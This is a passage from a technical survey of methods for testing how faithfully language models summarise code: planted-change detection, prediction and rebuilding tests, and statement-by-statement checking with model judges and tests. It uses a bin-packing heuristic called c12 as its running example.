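The fresh session matters because a model that could still see its first summary might copy it, or might find the change by comparing the two versions of the code. The result of the test is a detection rate:

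detection rate = changes that a rater can identify from the two summaries / planted changes that alter behaviour

Li and Shin (2024), in *Mutation-based Consistency Testing for Evaluating the Code Understanding Capability of LLMs*, had already tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by planting changes in code. They showed the models the changed code next to the existing description and asked them to detect the inconsistency, which measures whether a model can find a contradiction when asked to look for one. Khatib and colleagues used only the prompt "Explain the following code snippet in plain English", which gave no hint that anything was wrong.

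### Changes that make no difference

The detection rate should include only changes that alter behaviour. If a change has no effect, a summary that stays the same is correct, and counting it as a miss makes the model look worse than it is.

A tester can easily make such a change to evolved code by accident. The bin-packing program from the worked example, c12, has eleven scores, and lowering any one of nine of them by 0.02 never affects where an item goes. The two exceptions are the score of 1 for gaps of 6 and 7, which would fall below the 0.99 that roomy bins get, and the 0.99 itself.

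A few changes of this kind can distort the results. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked twelve models whether pieces of hardware code met their specifications. Six of the 120 designs labelled faulty were logically equivalent to the correct version and had failed the test only because of how the simulator handles timing. These six accounted for half of the faults the models had apparently missed (59 of 118), so Mahmud removed them from the main results.

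For an evolved program, a tester can run both versions on the evaluator's inputs and compare their decisions, not just their scores.

Whether a code change should alter a summary also depends on what the summary describes. Replacing 0.99 with 0.5 in the `damped_step` function from the first section should change a summary of the function, but not a summary of its 800-iteration runs.

The opposite test uses changes that preserve behaviour, such as renaming variables, as Le and colleagues did. The wording of the summary may change, but its meaning should not. This control is important because a model that mechanically restates every line would get a high detection rate even if its summaries were useless. Khatib and colleagues planted only changes intended to alter behaviour, so their results don't include it.

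### Detection rates for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2

The first experiment used twelve Python programs that Khatib and colleagues had produced with GPT-4 and edited by hand. Three programs consisted of a single function, three of one class (a group of functions that share data), three of several classes, and three of several classes running in parallel threads.

The researchers planted 324 changes of three types, spread over the beginning, middle and end of the programs. A statement change removes, repeats or moves a line. A value change alters a constant or parameter, and a decision change alters an arithmetic or logical operator. Two of the researchers independently rated every pair of summaries and agreed on 96.6% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.928. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

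GPT-4's detection rate was 76.5% for single functions, 33.3% for single classes, 28.4% for programs with several classes and 17.3% for threaded programs. Its overall rate was 38.9%. Neither the type of change nor its position made a statistically significant difference.

The detection rate was much lower for the more complex programs, but the reason is not entirely clear. The median program length was 60 lines for detected changes and 116 for missed ones, so length may explain part of the apparent effect of complexity. Each category also contains only three programs, so one unusually difficult program could noticeably lower its category's rate.

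For the second experiment, Khatib and colleagues chose 50 programs at random from Less Basic Python Problems, a collection of difficult exercises that people wrote to avoid overlap with models' training data. They planted one change of each type in every program, and one researcher rated the results. They then repeated the test with GPT-5.2.

| Type of change | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 46.0% | 76.0% |
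| Decision | 44.0% | 88.0% |
| Value | 58.0% | 92.0% |
| All 150 changes | 49.3% | 85.3% |

Most of these programs are single functions, yet GPT-4 did much worse on them than on the single functions in the first experiment, possibly because it had helped write the earlier ones. The new programs were also meant to be hard.

GPT-5.2 missed 22 changes, 12 of them statement changes. These may be harder to notice because a deleted line leaves nothing to describe, while a wrong constant is still in the code. Khatib and colleagues consider these short programs a best case and didn't test GPT-5.2 on the more complex ones.

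### Omission and false description

A summary can fail this test by omitting the changed detail or describing it wrongly. Several examples of wrong descriptions involve merge sort, which splits a list in two, sorts each part and merges the results. The original function does this only if the list has more than one item. One planted change replaced "more than one" with "less than one", so the function left every non-empty list unsorted. GPT-4 still wrote that the function checks whether the length is greater than 1. Another change deleted a line that moves an index forward during the merge, but GPT-4 still described the index as moving.

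GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake with a hash map, a data structure that usually grows when it becomes too full. The original code measured fullness by dividing the number of items by the capacity, and compared the result with 0.7. The changed code multiplied the two numbers, so the result exceeded 0.7 as soon as the map contained one item. GPT-4's summary still gave the measure as "size divided by capacity".

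Khatib and colleagues give an example of omission in summaries of Kruskal's algorithm, which finds the links with the smallest total weight that connect all the points in a network. One of its functions finds and returns the representative of a group. The planted change removed the returned value, which breaks the rest of the program. Neither of GPT-4's summaries mentioned what the function returns, so the rater couldn't identify the change.

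This example also shows that the boundary is not always clear. In the second summary, GPT-4 wrote that the function "finds the root", meaning the representative. The changed function reaches the root but never passes it on, so a strict rater could call the sentence false.

A reader who notices that a summary is missing a detail can look it up in the code, but a false description gives them no reason to check. Some omission is also unavoidable, since a one-sentence summary has to leave out nearly everything.

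The detection rate counts a change as missed whether the model omits it or misdescribes it. Khatib and colleagues don't report how often each failure occurred, so the fall from 76.5% to 17.3% could mean that GPT-4 made more false statements about complex programs, or just that it described longer programs in less detail.

A better report would split the planted changes into three shares that add up to 100%: detected, omitted and falsely described. A model can avoid false statements by saying less, which a single score would hide. *RubberDuckBench* (2026), which tests how well AI assistants answer questions about code, already scores omissions and false statements separately and penalises false statements more heavily. On average, the models made false statements in answering 58.3% of the questions. Apart from Grok 4, the models with the fewest such answers had lower overall scores, mostly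 because they left out more.

### Planting a change in c12

In c12, any bin that would have more than 21 units left scores 0.99. Suppose a tester changes this score to 0.97. An item of 60 units then arrives when three bins have 78, 90 and 150 units free, in that order.

| Free space | Gap after placing the item | Original score | Changed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 18 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 90 | 30 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
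| 150 | 90 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The original program puts the item in the bin with 90 free, because that bin comes before the empty bin, which has the same score. The changed program puts it in the bin with 78 free.

The original c12 never leaves a gap of 16 to 21 units, but this small edit makes it prioritize such gaps whenever it can't find a tight fit. Most of that space would be wasted, so the edited program would probably need more bins.

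A loose summary could stay the same. The next table shows four sentences a model might write about the changed program and how a rater would classify each one, assuming the first summary described the original correctly.

| Sentence about the changed program | True? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Without a tight fit, it looks for a bin where the item would leave 16 to 21 units. | Yes | Detected |
| Any gap above 21 scores 0.97. | Yes | Detected |
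| It strongly favours bins that the item almost fills. | Yes | Omitted |
| Without a tight fit, it uses the first bin where the item would leave at least 22 units. | No | Falsely described |

The first two sentences both count as detections, but they are not equally useful. A reader who learns only that the score is now 0.97 has to compare it with the other ten scores to discover that items go to different bins. The merge-sort tests had the same problem. When a planted change made the function split only lists with more than two items, GPT-4 correctly described the new check, which Khatib and colleagues counted as a detection. But the part of the summary they quote doesn't mention that two-item lists would now stay unsorted.

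A stricter rater could require the summaries to show how the program's behaviour changed. For c12, the rater would check whether the summary tells a reader where an item would go, and would ignore whether it mentions the new number.

### When a model reports a bug

GPT-5.2 used words such as "bug", "incorrect" or "will crash" for more than 48% of the changes it detected. Planted changes often break a well-known algorithm, and a model that has learned the usual version can detect the difference.

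However, a summary can point out a change without describing its effect. In another merge-sort test, the changed code divided the length of the list by 3 instead of 2 to find the splitting point. GPT-4 labeled this a mistake and gave the correct number. But if the rest of the function is standard, a two-item list splits into an empty list and the same two-item list, so the function keeps calling itself until the program crashes. The sentence Khatib and colleagues quote doesn't mention this.

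They also found many cases in which GPT-4 or GPT-5.2 noticed a change but still described the code as if it worked as intended. They suggest that the models may succeed by recognising when code departs from familiar patterns, without reasoning deeply about what it does.

If so, the results may not carry over to evolved programs, because a new one may have no familiar version to compare it with. For example, c12 with a score of 0.97 isn't a broken copy of a textbook algorithm, and nothing in the code indicates that the number should be 0.99. The model would have to work out the effect from the scores and the bin sizes. c12 is no longer an ideal test case, though, because its code has been public since 2023 and newer models may have seen it.

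A model might also report a bug where there isn't one. For example, c12 scores very loose fits above moderately loose ones. This is central to its strategy, but it looks like a mistake to anyone who expects BestFit.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that language models rejected correct code more often when they had to explain their verdict and propose a fix than when they gave only a verdict. Averaged over the study's models and benchmarks, the false-rejection rate rose from 41.9% to 60.7%.

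In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models and found rejection rates of 14.9% and 20.3% under the same scoring. Many of these rejections were justified, because some programs labelled correct contained real defects. After Farrag corrected the labels, the rates were 3.7% and 5.9%, although this calculation pooled the results differently and included Java programs.

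The rates varied much more in Mahmud's hardware tests, where the twelve models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs. Some rejections relied on requirements about timing or coding style that were not in the specification.

The models in these studies could compare the code with a written requirement. A model summarising an evolved program may have only the code and some background, which makes it harder to tell a mistake from an unusual idea that works. Raters should therefore record separately whether a summary describes the behaviour correctly and whether it calls something a bug.

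### Newer models and larger programs

Khatib and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash on one sample from each of their four categories of program and saw the same kinds of failure. No one seems to have published a repeat of the summary test on models newer than GPT-5.2. The best evidence about those models comes from studies that asked them to find faults.

In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) planted 610 one-line faults in short solutions to programming exercises. The faults were similar to those in the summary test, such as changed numbers, swapped operators and wrong variables. Agents based on three recent models located between 98.2% and 99.9% of the faults without running the code.

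Daxerer and colleagues then rewrote the faulty programs in ways that preserved their behaviour, for example by renaming variables, restructuring loops or adding code that does nothing. The agents still located 96.7% to 99.9% of the faults. In earlier work that Daxerer and colleagues cite, similar rewrites caused models to miss 78% of the faults they had previously found.

Farrag's results are similar. When the six models correctly rejected a faulty program, their explanations identified the planted defect in 99.5% of cases, according to model judges. Farrag tested the judges on 30 genuine explanations and 30 altered to blame an unchanged line, and they classified all 60 correctly. Khatib and colleagues rated every pair by hand, so using judges checked this way could make the summary test much less work.

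Recent models can find nearly all planted changes in short programs, at least when they have something to compare the code with. Daxerer and colleagues gave the agents a description of the problem and told them that the code contained exactly one bug. A model in the summary test gets neither piece of information. Even if it can find a fault on request, it may still not mention the fault when asked for a plain explanation.

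*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested whether models could predict the output of familiar programs after changes to their inputs or rewrites that preserved their meaning. Accuracy generally fell a little, but GPT-5.2's fell substantially. The model's 85.3% detection rate on standard exercises may therefore overstate how well it would describe unusual code.

Finding faults is much harder in large programs. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on ten models to look for bugs in 20 software projects with an average of 57,000 lines. They compared the agents' findings with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents that searched a whole project at once found less than 1% of these bugs. When agents examined a few files at a time, the best configuration found 20.8%.

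The agents overlooked most of the bugs that maintainers went on to fix, but a panel of models judged 84% of a sample of the agents' other reported bugs to be real. Evolved programs are usually between the short exercises and these projects in size, and there are no detection rates for summaries of programs that size.

Planted changes may also be easier to notice than natural faults in model-written code. Mahmud compared planted faults with real ones from a language model's failed attempts to write the same 42 hardware designs. The twelve models reviewing the code missed 9 of 504 planted faults and 28 of 504 real ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted fault usually changes one visible symbol, while a real one is part of code that a model generated to look right.

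Paina and colleagues found that wrong arithmetic, faulty comparisons and similar local errors made up 19% of the agents' findings but only 10% of the bugs maintainers fixed. Incomplete handling of inputs, such as a missing branch for a type of input the program should support, made up 8% of the findings but 18% of the fixes. Many planted changes are swapped operators or altered numbers, the kinds of error the agents report most readily.

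Khatib and colleagues suggest making the test more realistic by using changes from a project's own history. Evolved programs suit this because the search usually stores every ancestor and edit. A tester could summarise a parent and its descendant in separate sessions, then check whether the two summaries reveal the edit between them. The tester could also run both programs on the evaluator's inputs to see whether their behaviour differs.

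## Testing a summary by predicting or rebuilding the program from it

One way to test a summary is to give it to someone without the code and see how much of the program's behaviour they can recover. This is a more direct check of what a reader can do with the summary than planting changes in the program, which only tests whether a model notices the difference between two versions.

### How the tests work

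A prediction test has four steps:

1. The tester runs the program on a set of inputs and records the outputs.
2. A reader, either a person or a language model, receives the summary and the inputs but not the code.
3. The reader predicts the output for each input.
4. The tester compares the predictions with the recorded outputs.

In a rebuilding test, the reader writes a new program from the summary alone, and the tester runs it and the original on the same inputs. Writing a program takes more work than making one prediction, but the tester can then compare thousands of outputs with almost no extra work.

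Both tests produce the same measure:

agreement = test inputs on which the predicted or rebuilt output equals the original's / all test inputs

The tester has to decide which output to compare. If a rebuilt version of the bin-packing program c12 scored the tightest fits 10 instead of 4, it would still place every item identically, so it makes more sense to compare the chosen bins than the scores. Each placement also changes the bins available to later items, so if the two programs pack a sequence separately, one early difference can cause many later ones. The tester should therefore give both programs the same bins at every step.

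Agreement means little without a baseline. Someone who knows only that a program packs bins can guess that it works like BestFit, and will often be right. What matters is how much the summary adds:

lift = agreement with the summary − agreement with only the task name

### Two summaries of c12

The summary "tight fits first, otherwise leave plenty of room" is loose, so its reader has to decide what "tight" and "plenty" mean. In this example, the reader counts gaps of up to 10 as tight, picks the smallest of them, and otherwise uses the emptiest bin already in use. A second reader has the exact rule from the worked example, and a third knows only the task name and assumes BestFit. Every item in the table has size 60, and the bin with 150 units free is empty.

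| Free space in each bin, in order | c12's choice | Exact rule | Loose summary | Task name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68, 81, 90, 150 | 90 | 90 | 68 | 68 |
| 63, 85, 150 | 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| 75, 95, 150 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 75 |
| 65, 64, 150 | 65 | 65 | 64 | 64 |
| 85, 110, 150 | 85 | 85 | 110 | 85 |
| 76, 100, 150 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| **Agreement** | | **100%** | **50%** | **33%** |

The exact rule has a lift of 67 percentage points, and the loose summary has a lift of 17. In the fifth row, the loose summary misleads its reader, who looks for plenty of room, while BestFit happens to give the right answer.

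A reader who counted only gaps of up to 5 as tight would also get the first row right, raising agreement to 67% with the same summary. Using several readers is therefore worthwhile.

The choice of cases matters just as much. If every case resembled the second row, all three readers would score 100%. c12 differs from BestFit in four of the six rows, and there the readers' agreement rates are 100%, 50% and 0%.

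### Early versions of the tests

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested whether a reader of a language model's explanation for its own answer can predict the model's answers to related questions. They called this property counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly. The questions have to be new because an explanation often gives away the answer to the original one. Similarly, a program summary that includes a worked example gives away the program's output for that example.

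Readers could also reply that the explanation didn't settle a question, and Chen and colleagues excluded those questions when calculating accuracy. They separately measured how varied the remaining questions were, so that a narrow explanation wouldn't look as useful as a general one. Readers' predictions from explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right about 80% of the time on yes/no questions, where guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy didn't correlate with how plausible people found the explanations.

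A "can't tell" option would also help with c12's loose summary. A reader could choose it instead of guessing whether a gap of 8 is tight, and the tester could then distinguish a vague summary from a false one.

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of more than 2,000 small functions to test automatic descriptions. A language-model agent could run each function but not see its code. For functions on text strings, the agent wrote both a description and a program. The program was run on ten inputs, and its outputs had to match the function's exactly. To test the description, another model was given it along with three input-output pairs and had to pick the pair that fitted.

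With GPT-4 as the agent, the success rate on string functions was 23% for the programs and 82% for the descriptions. Schwettmann and colleagues note that vague or slightly wrong descriptions pass more easily when the test is to pick a pair. The loose summary of c12 would probably also do well on that test, since it is easily good enough to tell c12 apart from two unrelated functions.

*OctoPack* (Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced HumanEvalExplain, a benchmark in which a model explains a short function and then rewrites the whole function from its own explanation. The new version has to pass every unit test. GPT-4 succeeded on 64.6% of the Python functions and on 52.1% across six programming languages. Given the benchmark's original descriptions instead, it solved 86.6% of the Python problems. That comparison slightly overstates how much its own explanations left out, because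 the original descriptions include sample inputs and outputs.

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024) added a baseline in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*. They replace a passage in a code file with a model's description of it, then have the same model rewrite the passage from the description and the surrounding code. To measure how much the description contributes, they repeat the test with the uninformative text "TODO: Implement." in its place.

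Comparing the result with a baseline, in which the model guesses the code without a description, can change the verdict on a model's descriptions. On the HumanEval benchmark, Gemini Nano 2 and a version of PaLM 2 rebuilt almost the same share of functions, 18.9% and 18.3%. But descriptions accounted for only 3.7 percentage points of Gemini Nano 2's result, compared with 9.8 for PaLM 2, because Gemini Nano 2 was better at guessing the code without them.

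### A rebuilding test from 2026

Unit tests often don't exist, and requiring a function to pass all of them gives an all-or-nothing result. *SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) instead measures how often a function rebuilt from the summary agrees with the original. A language model writes the new function from the summary, the original's signature (its name, parameters, and input and output types) and the names of the libraries the original imports. A program called a fuzzer then generates test inputs automatically, and the score is the share of inputs on which the two functions return identical outputs.

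They tried this on summaries of 500 Python functions. To check the scores, they independently chose the more correct summary in pairs describing the same function. They agreed on a preference for 84 pairs, and the preferred summary had the higher agreement score in 96% of them. When two models read the code and scored the summaries directly, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human preference in 51% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 60%. A model that gave both summaries the same score would presumably have counted as wrong, so these figures don't necessarily mean that the models were close to guessing.

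This is good evidence that running rebuilt code can rank summaries better than a judge that only reads. The scores are harder to interpret, because Dristi and Dwyer don't subtract the score a model could get by rebuilding the function from its signature alone. Many of their functions come from well-known benchmarks, and a model may recognise one from its name and parameters. Most of the summarising models averaged between 0.75 and 1.00, but part of those scores may not come from the summaries.

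Nobody seems to have published a test that predicts an evolved program's behavior from its summary, or one that rebuilds the program from it. The missing baseline, rebuilding the program from its function header alone, might matter less for evolved programs, since no one could write c12 that way.

### Readers who don't use the summary

A model acting as the reader may rely on what it already knows rather than on the summary. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* using text classifiers, including one that infers people's professions from their biographies. Language models had to predict each classifier's output, with or without an explanation of how it worked.

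Half of the test cases were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a reader who always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Given only a task description and the class names, the reader models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes on those datasets. Explanations improved the scores only slightly for three of the four reader models, and telling a model to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

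Hiding the class names behind labels such as "Class_1" creates another problem, because an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues found that a dummy explanation that only matched labels to classes beat every real method, although it contained no information about the classifier. Similarly, if a tester hid the fact that c12 packs bins, a summary could get a high lift just by mentioning it. The baseline reader should therefore know the task name.

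Poché and colleagues recommend including such a dummy explanation, using several reader models, and over-sampling the classifier's mistakes. For an evolved program, the equivalent of a mistake is a case where it departs from the standard algorithm, like the four rows in the c12 table.

Studies of how well models explain their own behaviour disagree about how much the explanations help a reader predict that behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports gains averaged over five reader models and concludes that the explanations help. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that explanations from two ordinary Qwen models gave its five reader models no advantage over reading the conversation alone. After extra training in explaining themselves, the Qwen models helped the weaker readers and misled the stronger ones, because their explanations were specific and confident but often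 wrong. Some of the disagreement may arise because *Would this change your answer?* concentrated on unusual behaviour and mistakes.

Readers can also serve as their own baseline. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people and models predict before seeing the explanation and again afterwards. For c12, this would show which predicted placements the summary corrected and which it made wrong.

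### Summaries that copy the code

The easiest way to pass a rebuilding test is to repeat the program in words. A summary could say that a gap of up to 2 scores 4, a gap of up to 3 scores 3, and so on through all eleven branches of c12. A reader could rebuild the program perfectly from this summary without being told that c12 avoids gaps of 8 to 21.

Muennighoff and colleagues delete any passage of 20 or more characters that an explanation shares with the code, and limit each explanation to the length of the original description. Allamanis and colleagues allow 128 characters, and warn that a model trained to maximise the rebuilding score could learn to copy its input. These rules stop literal copying, but a line-by-line paraphrase of a short function can still satisfy them.

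*Code Generation Based Grading* (Smith and Zilles, 2023) used GPT-4 to turn 6,380 exam answers in which students described short pieces of code back into programs, and marked an answer correct if its program passed the tests. The marks agreed moderately with those of human graders (Cohen's kappa 0.58). In most disagreements, the automatic method accepted an answer that the graders rejected. For example, "the sum of the elements divided by the length" produces the right program, but the graders wanted students to recognise an average.

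*Counting the Trees in the Forest* (2025) divides a student's description into segments to see whether it goes through the code piece by piece or states an overall purpose. *ReDefining Code Comprehension* (2025) asks students for a function name instead of a description, which is too short to copy the code into. A name could suit an averaging function but would be a poor summary of c12.

*SONAR* scores this separately. Three models each write three programs from the summary, with instructions to keep any implementation details it contains. If all nine programs look alike, the summary probably specified the code in detail, and its abstraction score is low. Most modern models scored between 0.25 and 0.50. A vague summary can score well, so the score is useful only alongside agreement. A low score is not always a fault, because an exact account of c12 has to include the thresholds.

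A tester could also ask about consequences, such as whether c12 can ever leave a gap of 15. A reader with only the list of scores would find this hard to answer.

### Repairs, gaps and noise

When a summary leaves something out, the model rebuilding the program fills the gap with whatever is usual. Vallecillos Ruiz, Grishina and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Latent Automated Program Repair Capabilities of Large Language Models*, used this tendency to repair programs. They had models translate faulty Java functions into English and back, without asking for a repair. With GPT-4, this produced versions that passed all the tests for 100 of 164 functions, and the researchers judged 97 of those correct. They suggest that each translation moves the code towards its most common form, which usually has no bug.

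This can distort agreement in either direction. The model may rebuild a conventional program correctly from a poor summary, or it may replace an unusual feature that the summary described accurately with a more common one. For example, someone rebuilding c12 from a short but true summary might add a preference for the fullest bin because bin-packing programs normally have one. The result doesn't show whether the error arose in the summary or in the rebuilding.

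Khatib and colleagues considered rebuilding for their tests with planted changes but rejected it for a related reason. They thought noise from rebuilding could hide whether the summary had captured the change, since many of their changes affect a single comparison or returned value.

Later results give this concern some support. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) had models work out a program's output and then recover the input from it. The models lost information and invented details, even with fine-tuning or advanced prompts. When Dristi and Dwyer replaced the model that rebuilds the code, the summaries ranked much the same, but individual scores moved by 0.04 to 0.06 on average. A shift of that size could easily hide a planted change that affects 2% of inputs.

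Averaging over several rebuilt programs reduces the noise. Allamanis and colleagues ran their HumanEval experiment ten times and found a standard deviation of only 1.11 percentage points. That figure is for the average over the whole benchmark, and the result for one summary could vary far more. Rebuilding the program from an exact description written by hand would also help, because any failures would show how much noise comes from the rebuilding itself.

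To test a planted change, the tester could limit the test to inputs on which the original and changed programs behave differently. With the previous section's change to c12, a program rebuilt from the summary of the changed version should put the item of 60 in the bin with 78 units free instead of the one with 90. This makes a small change visible even if it rarely affects ordinary runs.

### Which inputs to test

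If a branch of a program applies to a share p of all inputs, a random sample of n inputs misses it with probability (1 − p)^n. For a branch that applies to 1% of inputs, a sample of 100 misses it 37% of the time. Even when the sample includes the branch, a summary that omits it usually loses very little agreement with the program.

*FIND* contains functions designed to expose this. Some of its numeric functions follow a simple formula except on an interval 5 to 20 units long, where they return something else. The tests cover a range of 256 units, so a description that omits one such interval can still be right on 92% to 98% of the range. GPT-4 sometimes overlooked these intervals. *FIND* also includes functions on facts, such as one that returns a country's capital except in South America. For these functions, two of the ten test cases are chosen from the exception.

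The source of the inputs also determines which claim the test checks. A summary saying that `damped_step`, from the first section, returns the step unchanged would match the function on every input from the 800-iteration runs, but much less often on a fuzzer's inputs if these include large iteration counts. For c12, a fuzzer might generate combinations of bins that never occur in practice. Inputs recorded during the evaluator's runs, plus extra cases for rare branches, are better for testing a summary of what an evolved program does in those runs.

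Comparing final scores, as systems that search over stated principles do, cannot replace comparing outputs, because two programs can choose different bins and still use the same number of them. Herrmann and Pallez's smoothed version of c12 is close to what someone might rebuild from a good but slightly simplified summary, and it usually needs exactly as many bins as the original. Yet in the fourth row of the c12 table, it would choose the bin with 64 units free instead of the one with 65.

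## Checking a summary statement by statement

A rebuilding test can show that a summary leads to the wrong output on 17% of inputs, but not which sentence caused the errors. To find out, someone has to split the summary into statements and check each one against the code. This produces a list of errors that a person or a model can correct.

### Splitting the text

Take this invented summary of c12, the bin-packing program from the worked example:

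> c12 is a robust heuristic that uses the tightest bin whenever the item would leave at most 7 units free. Otherwise, it uses the earliest bin that would keep at least 22 units free, which reduces wasted space.

These two sentences contain four statements.

| Statement | Verdict |
|---|---|
| If some bin would have at most 7 units left, c12 uses the tightest one. | False, because gaps of 0 and 2 get the same score and the earlier bin wins |
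| If no bin would have at most 7 units left, c12 uses the earliest one that would have at least 22 left. | True for the bins and items c12 evolved on |
| Choosing bins this way reduces wasted space. | Plausible, but reading the code can't settle it |
| c12 is robust. | Unclear until someone defines "robust" |

Splitting a sentence into statements changes its wording. For example, "otherwise" means nothing on its own, so the second row spells out the condition. A model can do this rewriting but may alter the meaning, so it is safest to keep the original sentence beside each statement. Splitting only at full stops avoids that risk, but then one verdict has to cover several claims, such as a correct account of what c12 does and an untested reason for doing it.

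### Model judges

The cheapest checker is a model judge, which receives the code and a statement and decides whether they agree. *ReFEree* (Bae, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for summaries of code in large projects. It splits a summary into sentences and checks each one for four types of inconsistency. To identify these types, Bae and colleagues had three models summarise 100 real functions, and three people marked the errors in the 300 summaries. The examples in the table come from one summary of a function that converts web addresses.

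| Type | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 14% | The summary mentions `urlparse`, but the code calls `urlsplit` |
| Type | 15% | The summary describes the result as a list, but it is a string |
| Functionality | 35% | According to the summary, the function returns the parts of the address, but it joins them together again |
| Irrelevant context | 33% | The summary adds that the function is useful in web crawlers, which the code can't confirm |

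The last type is especially relevant to evolved programs, because most explanations of why a program scores well cannot be confirmed from the code. A judge would be right to flag these explanations as unsupported, but they may still be true.

Summaries often describe functions that the code calls, so the judge's prompt needs to include those functions too. ReFEree builds a graph of the whole project that shows which functions, classes and variables depend on which others. It follows these links one step from the code under review and adds the linked code to the prompt. It doesn't go further because distant code tends to add more noise than information.

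For c12, this search would probably miss the bin capacity and the item sizes, because it looks only for what c12 itself uses. Anyone applying the method to an evolved program should add the evaluator by hand.

ReFEree's final score is the share of checks that find no problem. A four-sentence summary gets sixteen checks, so one failed check gives a score of 15/16, or 0.94, even if the error would mislead readers. The list of failed checks is more useful than the score. Neither the list nor the score covers omissions, so a summary that leaves out everything difficult can still get a perfect score.

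Bae and colleagues compared ReFEree's scores with human ratings of summaries of 1,825 Python functions and 230 Java functions. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the average correlation was 0.459 for Python and 0.480 for Java, where 1 is perfect. The best earlier method, which rates the summary as a whole, reached 0.400 and 0.406. Without the extra code from the project, ReFEree's correlations fell to 0.404 and 0.438, so nearly all of the improvement for Python depended on that code.

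The judge agreed with the human labels on about 93% of individual sentences. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a judge that always answered "consistent" would be right. The test may also favour model judges, because ChatGPT wrote the summaries with deliberate errors of the four types, and three models proposed the labels before people corrected them.

### Judges that share the summariser's mistakes

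A judge that reads the same misleading comment as the summariser may draw the same wrong conclusion. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) lists comments that describe the wrong task as one thing that can bias model judges of code.

Using several judges helps less than one might expect, because their errors overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

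n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For ten judges built from five small open models, ρ was 0.206, so the panel provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

More accurate models shared more errors. Three judges from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. Combining six leading models with five small ones raised the effective number of independent judges to 3.8, but the majority vote of the three leading models was still slightly more accurate than the larger panel (93.3% against 91.5%).

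These judges were choosing the better of two answers, so the numbers may differ for statements about code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found little difference between leading models from the same company and those from different companies, so a judge from another company may not be as independent as it looks.

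Judges can also favour their own text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges also gave higher scores to other models from their own family, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

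A judge model may seem to favour its own answers partly because the questions are hard. A model that gets a hard question wrong is likely to misjudge other answers to it too, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore counts only how much more often a judge favours its own poor answer than an equally poor answer from a comparable model.

The evidence for self-preference is weaker when models judge code. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo overrated its own programs only negligibly more than those of other models, and the other judges showed no such bias. GPT-4 Turbo's much bigger problem was approving half of the Java functions that failed their tests. Current models are probably much better at spotting incorrect code, but a judge that only reads the code can still miss what running it would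 reveal.

### Checking statements with tests

A test runs the code on a particular input and compares the result with the expected one. Two recent systems use tests to check documentation, but in opposite directions.

*METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) starts from the code's behaviour. The tool EvoSuite runs a Java method on various inputs and writes tests that record the outputs. GPT-3.5 then receives the documentation and one recorded output, but not the method's code, and classifies the output as correct, incorrect or undecidable according to the documentation. In one example, a planted bug made a method for extracting a package name return "ine" for the input "line.separator". According to the documentation, it should have returned "line".

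The recorded output can't be wrong about what the code did, so the remaining risk is that the model misjudges the text. To reduce this risk, METAMON also shows the model the opposite claim, in this case that the output is not "ine". A consistent model should reverse its answer. METAMON asks each version five times and combines the answers:

score = (Σ a_i − Σ b_i) / 10

Each a_i is an answer about the recorded output, and each b_i is an answer about the opposite claim. "Correct" counts as 1, "incorrect" as −1 and "undecidable" as 0. A score near −1 means the model's answers consistently indicate a conflict between the documentation and the behaviour. If the model answers "correct" for both the recorded output and the opposite claim, the two answers cancel out and the score is 0.

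Lee and colleagues tried this on 9,482 pairs of tests and documentation, half of them with outputs that a planted bug had made wrong. When METAMON flagged every pair with a score of −0.1 or lower, 72% of the flagged pairs were inconsistent (its precision), and it found 48% of all the inconsistent pairs (its recall). Stricter thresholds brought the precision close to 100%, but METAMON then found only 1% to 2% of the inconsistent pairs. Without the opposite claims, a negative score was no better than chance at identifying a wrong output.

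The model confidently approved 21 wrong outputs. Five came from vague documentation or missing context, and the other 16 came from reasoning errors, such as treating one half as less than one third. Newer models should make far fewer reasoning errors.

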